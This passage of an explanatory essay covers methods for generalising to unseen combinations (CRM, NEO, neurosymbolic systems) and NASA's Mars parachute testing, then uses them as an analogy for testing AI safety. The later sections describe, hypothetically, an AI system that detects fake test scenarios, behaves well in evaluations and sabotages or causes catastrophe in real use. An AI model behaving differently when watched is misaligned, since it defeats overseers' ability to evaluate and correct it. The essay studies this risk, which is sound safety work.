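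A small sample of combinations is often enough to extrapolate to the rest. If there are $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, and $d$ is sufficiently large, $2c(md+d\log d)$ randomly chosen combinations are enough to extrapolate to all $d^m$ with a probability above $1-1/c$. For three attributes with 100 values each, a probability above 90 per cent requires about 15,000 of the million combinations, if 100 counts as sufficiently large.

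The guarantee also requires a perfect fit to the training distribution, the correct proportion of each group at test time, and images of each group that look the same at test time as in training. Real photographs will not meet all these conditions exactly, so the experiments matter more than they would for a method with weaker conditions.

### CRM's results when a whole group is missing

Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from both the training and the validation data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in per cent, averaged over the choice of removed group. Logit correction, another method that uses group labels, adjusts a model's scores for group frequencies. The last column shows ERM with every group present. It is empty for NICO++, whose training data already lack some combinations.

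| Data set | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM | ERM, no group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 62.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 52.0 |
| MetaShift (animals in context) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 63.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 68.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
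| NICO++ (objects in context) | 35.3 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 40.3 | – |

CRM had the highest score on all six datasets, though its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the standard error of 4.3 points. On four of the other five, CRM trained without one group beat ERM trained on every group. CRM's lead on CelebA grew from 14 points to 28.9 when the researchers added three more attributes. The correction step accounts for much of CRM's success. When Mahajan and colleagues kept the offsets learned in training, CRM's score on Waterbirds fell to 55.7.

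CRM did not always have the best average accuracy. On Waterbirds it got 87.1 per cent of all test pictures right, against 88.3 per cent for logit correction. CRM also needs a label for every attribute of every training example, and large web collections do not have these labels.

### Learning reusable steps from before and after

CRM uses attributes that people have named. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to get a network to discover the parts itself. Their model, NEO, trains on pairs of observations, one from before and one from after a hidden sequence of operations. In one task, an object moves around a 10-by-10 grid. In another, a number is multiplied in turn by factors chosen from 2, 3, 5 and 7.

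NEO has a limited list of symbols, which start out meaningless. At each step, one network picks a symbol and another network, shared by all examples, applies it to the current state. Training favours the shortest sequence of symbols that reproduces the "after" observation. Another term in the training objective keeps every intermediate state close to something that could be a real observation, and NEO scored zero on every test without it.

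Baek and colleagues tested NEO by having it infer a sequence of operations from one pair and then apply that sequence to a new input. NEO therefore gets one worked example of each new combination at test time. Training used sequences of one to three operations and included a third of the possible combinations. A perfect score is 100.

| Task and model | Familiar combinations | Held-out combinations | Longer sequences |
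|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: one code per sequence | 98.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grid: NEO | 91.1 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| Grid: NEO with search | 97.0 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Arithmetic: one code per sequence | 66.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic: NEO | 79.2 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| Arithmetic: NEO with search | 80.9 | 75.9 | 52.4 |

The comparison model, which stores each whole sequence as one code, did well on familiar combinations and failed on everything else. NEO easily recombined movements in sequences of up to eight, but long multiplications were much harder for it. To get from 73 to 273,750, for example, it has to find six factors in a row and do exact arithmetic with large numbers.

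The search version samples up to 1,024 candidate sequences and takes a majority vote. Its large gains in arithmetic suggest that NEO had learned the individual multiplications but often picked the wrong ones, and Baek and colleagues conclude the same. NEO's success also depended on how strongly training favoured short sequences. In a version with 36 symbols, a stronger preference lowered the grid score on held-out combinations from 97.6 to 16.0, because NEO then learned familiar combinations as single steps.

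All the tasks are artificial. They have a few discrete operations, no randomness and short sequences, so they suit NEO's assumption that a small set of reusable steps explains every change.

### Writing the rules in

Developers who know the rule can build it into the system instead of relying on a network to discover it. Neurosymbolic systems do this by combining neural networks with explicit rules or logical solvers. For example, to add two handwritten numbers, a network can read the digits and an ordinary program can add them. The network then has to learn to recognise ten digits instead of learning every possible sum, and the program works for numbers of any length.

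Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the case for this approach in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They cite systems that generalised from short additions to long ones, and from a few disks to more in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A rule can also reject any output that violates a specification during use, whereas a penalty in training only makes violations less likely. Their paper grew out of a workshop discussion and does not claim to survey the field. They call the evidence on unfamiliar cases encouraging but limited to structured settings, and present the wider benefit as a hypothesis.

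A wrong rule does more damage than a weak preference, because more data cannot correct it. If a program adds the risks of two drugs that interact, it will predict 7 per cent however many records of patients on one drug or neither are added. Marra and colleagues also warn that an overly strict rule can force answers away from what the data show.

A network trained with a correct rule can still fail if it attaches the wrong meaning to the rule's symbols. Suppose a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should. The error becomes apparent only when someone reuses those labels in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must not hit a pedestrian. In a simpler example from Marra and colleagues, a network is given three pictures of digits and only the rule that the first two digits add up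 to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every picture as 0.

Labels for the intermediate symbols reduce this risk but require human work. Exact reasoning over many uncertain symbols can also become computationally intractable, and faster approximations may weaken the guarantees that made explicit rules attractive.

### Paying with assumptions or with data

IRM, CRM, NEO and neurosymbolic systems replace training examples of the missing case with an assumption about it. Depending on the method, they also need domain labels, attribute labels, extra computing at test time or an expert who can write down the rules. The more serious drawback is that the assumption may be wrong, and a test on the training distribution may not reveal it.

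The alternative is to collect the missing cases. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to gather a small labelled set of cartoons. Once the training data include a few examples of a held-out combination, it is rare rather than absent, and GroupDRO becomes useful. With every group present, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 87.3 per cent on Waterbirds and 91.0 per cent on CelebA, well above CRM's scores with a group missing. But the developer has to know which cases are missing and be able to obtain them, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with ten values each give 100,000 combinations.

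Randomly recolouring every training picture stops a network from relying on colour, and it is much cheaper than taking new pictures. But it assumes that colour is irrelevant, which would be dangerous for a network that has to tell a red traffic light from a green one.

A small amount of new data can extend CRM's guarantee to many missing combinations if the developer accepts its assumption. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, and the training data pair five of the colours only with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes. Fifty combinations are missing, and CRM's theorem covers none of them. If the developer adds one combination that links the two halves, the theorem covers the other 49. Adding a second link would let the developer check the assumption, while ERM alone would offer no guarantee for the 48 still missing.

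## Relying on systems in conditions that cannot be tested: Mars parachutes and AI

NASA cannot try out a parachute on Mars before the landing that depends on it. Its engineers test parachutes on Earth and use physics to predict how they will perform on Mars. Some writers on AI safety argue that developers of very capable AI systems will face a harder version of this problem, because the developers cannot safely create the situations that matter most and have no comparable theory to connect those situations with their tests.

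### Full size or full speed

A Mars lander is still moving faster than sound when its parachute opens. Every American Mars lander has used a disk-gap-band parachute, which has a disk of fabric at the top, an open gap below it and then a band. *ASPIRE Aerodynamic Models and Flight Performance* (Muppidi, 2021) lists the tests done for each one. For the two Viking landers of 1976, NASA tested the design in wind tunnels, in drops at low altitude and in supersonic flights at high altitude.

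Later missions kept the basic design without new supersonic flight tests, although Kevlar and nylon replaced Dacron, the canopies and their loads grew, and the design margins shrank. Engineers tested full-size canopies at subsonic speed and small models at supersonic speed, so the combination of a new full-size canopy and supersonic speed was held out. Muppidi calls the relationship between subsonic tests and supersonic performance unclear.

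The parachute that carried the Curiosity rover in 2012 was one of these. It opened at 1.7 times the speed of sound (Mach 1.7) and worked as planned. The missing test did no harm, probably because the parachute was a variant of a proven design. However, one success does not show how close a parachute came to failing. Dutta, Karlgaard and colleagues report in *Advanced Supersonic Parachute Inflation Research Experiments Pre-flight Trajectory Modeling and Post-flight Reconstruction* that analysis after the landing found a lower strength margin in this parachute than in those of earlier missions.

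### Two canopies that tore

NASA's Low-Density Supersonic Decelerator project (LDSD) flew two new kinds of parachute high above Hawaii, a disksail in 2014 and a ringsail in 2015. Both tore. SpaceNews reported that the first ripped very early in its inflation and the second ripped a split second after opening fully or almost fully.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which led the project, had estimated the disksail's limit for normal operation at 80,000 pounds of force, or 356 kilonewtons (kN), according to NASA JPL's *NASA Parachute Engineers Have Appetite for Destruction* (2014). Engineers expected the canopy to fail at 534 kN. For a ground test four months after the first flight, they prepared a rocket sled that could pull with up to 721 kN. By comparison, the load on the 2012 parachute peaked at about 156 kN on Mars.

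In the planned ground test, the canopy would open, a winch would draw it down to the sled, and the full load would build up over about five seconds. In supersonic flight, a parachute goes from a packed bundle to full size in about half a second. The sled could therefore apply an enormous pull without reproducing the fabric's rapid unfolding.

After the two failures, NASA engineers concluded that those moments were critical. Roelke, Green and Dutta explain in *Advanced Supersonic Parachute Inflation Research Experiment-2 (ASPIRE2) Parachute Modeling and Flight Mechanics* that the stress in the fabric may not peak when the total pull does. A canopy can pass a subsonic test at a raised load and still tear during a supersonic inflation at a lower one. Sonneveldt, O’Farrell and Clark (2018) are more cautious in *Overview of the First Two Flights of the ASPIRE Supersonic Parachute Test*, writing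 that subsonic tests may understate the stresses of supersonic ones "at least for some parachutes".

Nobody has established why the canopies tore. Lobbia, Ataei and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation of High-Fidelity Supersonic Parachute Deployment Modeling*, note that traditional design methods had not predicted the failures. Cadieux, Angel and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Supersonic Parachutes For Mars Entry, Descent & Landing*, still called the cause of the disksail's failure poorly understood. The leading hypothesis is that the disksail's large shoulder may have pulled the central disk flat too early in the inflation, so that the fabric tore under the increased load.

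It is tempting to treat LDSD as proof that a gap in testing leads to failure and the 2012 landing as an exception. But the two cases differ in several ways at once:

| | 2012 Mars parachute | LDSD parachutes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Variant of the Viking parachute | New disksail and ringsail |
| Diameter | 21 m | 30 m |
| Speed at inflation | Mach 1.7 | Above Mach 2 |
| Result | Worked | Both tore |

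Any of these differences could have mattered. In their cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues could attribute a failure to missing data because they trained the same network with and without the strong storms. No one flew a disksail of the older size at Mach 1.7, so the LDSD flights cannot separate the effect of missing coverage from that of a bad design. They do show that engineers could not use the existing tests to distinguish a good design from a bad one.

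### Testing the missing combination

In 2016 the team preparing the Perseverance rover set up a test programme called ASPIRE, which flew full-size disk-gap-band parachutes at supersonic speed. A rocket launched from Virginia carried each one to about 50 kilometres. As the payload fell back, its computer estimated the dynamic pressure,

$$q=\tfrac12\rho v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $v$ the speed of the payload. When $q$ reached a set value, a mortar fired the parachute out. This happened at around 40 kilometres, where Earth's air is thin enough to stand in for that of Mars.

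The first flight, SR01, tested the 2012 design under conditions close to those of the 2012 landing. The next two tested a canopy of the same shape in stronger materials, with target dynamic pressures about 50 and 100 per cent higher. All three parachutes survived. NASA JPL's *Mars 2020 Parachute a Go* gives the load in the third flight as about 85 per cent above what engineers expected on Mars.

Even these carefully planned tests did not stay within the predicted conditions. The second flight launched around noon instead of 8 a.m., on a day when the atmosphere was changing unusually fast. The dynamic pressure at full inflation was 747 pascals (Pa) instead of the intended 678, higher than in almost all of the roughly 2,000 flights that Dutta and colleagues had simulated. In the third flight, the canopy opened in 0.41 seconds, faster than in any of the simulations. The engineers had narrowed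 the range of inflation times in their model after the first flight, and the new range fit the second flight but not the third.

The number of successes is weak evidence by itself. NASA tested the strengthened canopy twice, and a parachute that failed half the time would pass both tests one time in four. The engineers had better grounds for confidence because they had tested the canopy well above the expected load and could compare the measured forces with a formula.

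### A formula with one unknown number

The formula starts from the momentum of the oncoming air. In each second, a mass of $\rho vS$ flows through an area $S$ at speed $v$, and its momentum is $\rho v^2S$, which equals $2qS$. An opening parachute turns a share $k$ of this into force, so the peak load is

$$F=k\cdot 2q\cdot S.$$

Here $S$ is the area of the open canopy as seen from the front. The canopy in the first flight was about 15.5 metres across when inflated, which makes $S$ about 189 square metres. With $q=495$ Pa and $k=0.77$,

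$$F=0.77\times2\times495\times189\approx144{,}000\text{ newtons},$$

or 144 kN. The sensors measured the same load. This agreement is no test of the formula, though, because the engineers calculated 0.77 from the measured load. A real test is to keep the values of $k$ and $S$ from the first flight and predict the other two:

| Flight | Dynamic pressure (Pa) | Load from the formula (kN) | Measured load at full inflation (kN) |
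|---|---|---|---|
| First | 495 | 144 (used to set $k$) | 144 |
| Second | 747 | 217 | 225 |
| Third | 1,020 | 296 | 300 |

The predictions are within 4 per cent, although the dynamic pressure in the third flight was twice that in the first. This extrapolation from a single example works because momentum conservation fixes the form of the rule, leaving only one number to measure. Wiedemer and colleagues' image model had a similar advantage because its designers built in the rule for combining shapes.

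But the formula covers only the first peak in the load. After opening, a canopy partly collapses and refills, which produces a second peak. O'Farrell, Sonneveldt and Clark (2018) found in *Reconstructed DGB Performance During the ASPIRE SR01 & SR02 Supersonic Flight Tests* that the second peak was higher in the second flight, at about 248 kN. This corresponds to a $k$ of 0.93, above the range of 0.70 to 0.90 that the engineers had allowed for before the flights. The parachute had enough strength in reserve and came back with minimal damage. Had it been designed to withstand exactly the predicted 217 kN, the load would have exceeded its strength by 14 per cent.

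An older formula for the opening load also fits past flights. It starts from the parachute's steady drag at subsonic speed and corrects for the Mach number. David Way of NASA, whose newer formula Dutta and colleagues cite, compared the two and found that they give similar loads at the low supersonic speeds of past missions, but that the newer one predicts notably larger loads above Mach 2. As with adding and multiplying in the opening table, choosing between them requires a further argument or another flight.

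NASA planned such flights for a 24-metre parachute that would open at Mach 2.1 or higher, as part of a mission to bring back samples from Mars. Roelke and colleagues describe the plans as of mid-2024, when the first test was due in early 2026. The engineers evidently did not think ASPIRE's success at lower speeds was enough to skip these flights.

### From Earth's air to Mars

The ASPIRE flights still differed from a landing on Mars in two ways. The first was the gas, since the atmosphere of Mars is mostly carbon dioxide. Muppidi's team simulated the same parachute in air and in carbon dioxide at Mach 1.75 and a dynamic pressure of 538 Pa. The speed was 558 metres per second in air and 422 in the denser carbon dioxide, but the average drag differed by only 2 per cent. A test in air is therefore a good substitute if it matches the Mach number and dynamic pressure, at least near Mach 1.75.

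The other difference was the object in front of the parachute. The rocket's payload was a slender body about 0.7 metres wide, whereas the capsule that lands on Mars is blunt and 4.5 metres wide. A blunt capsule leaves a broad wake of slowed air, which reduces the drag on the parachute behind it. In simulations, the average drag was about 15 per cent higher behind the slender payload, consistent with wind-tunnel studies from 1972. The test was therefore probably harsher on the parachute than the landing, which is safer than a test that was too mild.

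These calculations simplified the canopy to a rigid shell that lets no air through. The drag model overestimated drag above Mach 1.15 and predicted a dip near the speed of sound that did not appear in the flights, but the measurements stayed within the margins that the engineers had set around the model. The value of $k$ estimated for the 2012 landing, 0.83, is higher than the values for the first peaks in the ASPIRE flights, which were between 0.76 and 0.78. Lower drag behind a blunt capsule would suggest a lower value for the landing, although steady drag and the peak during opening are separate quantities.

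A more detailed simulation did no better at predicting the peak. Cadieux and colleagues modelled the fabric and the air together and overestimated the first peak of SR01 by about 10 per cent. Refining the grid on which the computer solves the equations changed the peak by less than 1 per cent, because every version used the same simplifications.

In 2021 the strengthened parachute opened over Mars and Perseverance landed safely. Engineers had already tested the parachute in flight at full size and supersonic speed together, and had calculated the effects of the change in gas and payload.

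### Dangerous situations that nobody can stage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the corresponding problem for AI "generalisation without room for mistakes". Suppose an AI system will one day be in a position to cause a catastrophe, for example because it runs important computer systems and nobody could stop it in time. Its developers need it to behave well in that position, but they cannot test it there, because a failed test would be the catastrophe. They have to train and test it where bad behaviour does limited harm, and its good behaviour then has to carry over at the first attempt.

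An average error rate is a poor guide to this kind of risk. If such situations make up a share $\delta$ of all cases, they add at most $\delta$ to the error rate, even though a single error in one of them can be irreversible.

Developers can simulate a dangerous situation, for instance by giving an AI system access to a fake company's servers, which it could sabotage. They can then test the system in situations that are real and harmless and in ones that look dangerous but are fake, but the combination of real and dangerous is still held out. If the system's behaviour depends only on what a situation looks like, and the fake is realistic enough, the tests will predict how it behaves in real danger. A system that can detect the fake may behave well in every test and badly in use, and developers will not be able to tell this from the test scores.

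Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by comparing the development of superhuman AI with launching a space probe. Engineers can work on a probe until launch, but afterwards nobody can reach it to repair a broken part. Probes sometimes fail even though careful people build them and the physics is well understood. They argue that developers can likewise correct an AI system only while it is too weak to prevent them, and that developers understand AI far less well than engineers understand a probe.

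Much depends on how large the step is from the last system that people can safely correct to the first that they can't. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may see milder versions of a failure early enough to learn from them, as NASA did by raising the dynamic pressure from flight to flight. If a new kind of behaviour appears only when a system is powerful enough to succeed at it, weaker systems will not show it. Carlsmith suggests studying in depth how behaviour carries over from some safe situations to others, in the hope of predicting behaviour in dangerous ones. Such a study would have the same weakness as a test that deletes part of a scientific record and asks a model to predict it, because the cases held out may differ from the truly unknown ones.

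### Whether good behaviour carries over by default

One argument for expecting an AI system to behave badly outside training is that, among the goals that would make it behave well in training, many more would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere than to good behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks fail on ordinary test data, since most functions that fit a training set do fail on it. Trained networks usually do well on test data because training does not pick a function at random. Inductive bias favours some functions over others, and it may favour those that behave well.

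This objection to counting arguments is sound, and it parallels Goldblum and colleagues' objection to no-free-lunch theorems. But Belrose and Pope point to success on data from the training distribution, where developers can check whether the bias suits the task. It does not follow that the bias also suits situations that nobody has tested.

Some evidence is encouraging. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions, using mostly English examples. It also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though examples of both were rare in that stage of training. Its pretraining data had included other languages and code, so it was applying a newly trained behaviour to familiar material. A language model's pretraining data likewise includes many accounts of honest and dishonest conduct in all kinds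 of situations, which may make "behave honestly" an easier rule to learn than "behave honestly when someone is checking".

The agents in CoinRun are a counterexample, since their bias favoured running to the end of the level over finding the coin. Belrose and Pope's reply therefore removes a reason to be confident of failure, but confidence in success would still require evidence about which goals a particular training method tends to produce.

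### What a questionnaire can measure

An easy way to look for such evidence is to describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. A critique from March 2026 objects to using answers to such questionnaires to predict how AI systems will behave once deployed.

The objection can be understood in terms of distribution shift, because a questionnaire's inputs and outputs have little in common with those of an AI agent at work. In a questionnaire, the model reads a short description and replies with a sentence or a letter. An agent receives documents, error messages and the results of its own earlier actions, and it produces commands that change files or send messages. If a model answers that it would never delete a customer's records, the developer learns what the model writes about deleting records, but the model might still delete some in the fortieth step of a long task, where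 nothing resembles the question.

Answers could still be useful if they correlated with behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both the questionnaire and realistic tasks, and measure how well the answers predict what the models do. NASA's engineers did something similar when they used a flight to determine $k$. But a relationship measured in harmless tasks might not hold in dangerous ones, and no physical law, such as that of momentum, fixes its form.

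### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A system that cannot be sure of acting well in a new situation might at least recognise the situation as new and hand the decision to someone else. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell worked out in 2024 when this strategy can succeed. In their model, a system faces a long series of situations, and $\mu_t$ is the chance that its action in round $t$ avoids a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one altogether is the product

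$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\dots\times\mu_T.$$

Small risks compound quickly in such a product. A system that is 99.9 per cent likely to be safe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees try every kind of action and learn from the mistakes, which is no use if one mistake ends the series. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the system ask a mentor what to do, and looked for a method that needs to ask less and less often.

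Their first result is that, in general, any method must either keep asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the right action can change arbitrarily from one situation to the next, the mentor's earlier answers don't show what to do in a new case, just as red triangles don't help predict blue ones without a further assumption.

The positive result adds two assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a class of rules that a system could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. And advice must carry over between similar situations. If $x'$ is a situation in which the mentor gave advice, then following that advice in situation $x$ may raise the risk by at most

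$$L\times(\text{distance between }x\text{ and }x')$$

for some constant $L$. Plaut and colleagues' method asks for help when a situation is too far from those in which it has relevant advice. As the series grows longer, the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero, and so does its extra risk compared with the mentor. In 2025 Plaut and others extended the approach to settings where an action can permanently change which situations come later.

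The guarantee depends on a measure of distance that reflects what matters for safety, and an experiment on CoinRun shows how hard such a measure is to obtain. Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues let trained agents ask a supervisor for help, and compared several rules for when to ask. Help consistently improved the results, but the rules based on an agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a distance computed from that state would place a level with a moved coin close to the training levels, even if it looks very different to a person.

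Language models give a somewhat better signal of when they are wrong on ordinary questions. Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Trinh studied 15 chat models on multiple-choice tests. The probability a model gave its chosen answer was an unreliable estimate of how often it would be right. However, among models that were good at the tests, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones, so the models scored better when they could decline to answer below some threshold. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and exam questions are very different from a situation unlike anything in training. A model could be wrong with high confidence in such a situation, and Škrinjar's and Schott's tests give reason to suspect this of any learned predictor.

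Asking also requires a mentor who knows the answer and can give it in time. For a parachute opening on Mars, no mentor knows the answer, and none could give it in time, because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive and the parachute opens in half a second.

### Where the comparison with parachutes holds and where it fails

For both Mars parachutes and AI, developers test the relevant conditions separately but rely on the system when those conditions occur together. Passing the separate tests does not establish that a system will work in the combined conditions, where the 2012 parachute worked but the LDSD canopies failed. The remedy is also similar up to a point, since a simulated emergency brings an AI test closer to the real case, as a rocket flight did for the parachutes.

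The comparison fails because developers cannot relate AI tests to real use in the way NASA's engineers could for parachutes. The engineers knew that the Mach number and the dynamic pressure largely determine the forces on a canopy, so they could match those two numbers and ignore many other differences between Earth and Mars. Nobody has found a similar short list of quantities that largely determine how an AI system behaves. Developers also have no agreed scale for temptation, so they cannot test a system at 185 per cent of the level it will meet in use. Unlike a parachute's behaviour, an AI system's can also depend on whether it is being tested.

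In other respects AI developers are better off. ASPIRE had three flights, whereas a developer can copy a model and run it through millions of simulated situations, varying one detail at a time. Developers can also inspect every number inside the model, although researchers can interpret only some of what they find. In most uses of AI, people can notice mistakes, such as a missorted letter or a badly drafted report, correct them and add the cases to the training data. Carlsmith's argument applies to the much smaller set of uses in which the first failure could be irreversible.

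Ian Clark, principal investigator of NASA's LDSD project, called the first torn canopy "such a blessing to this program" because it exposed a mistaken understanding of supersonic inflation before a mission depended on it. AI developers can benefit in the same way from failures in simulations and low-stakes uses, but only if the behaviour they fear also appears there.
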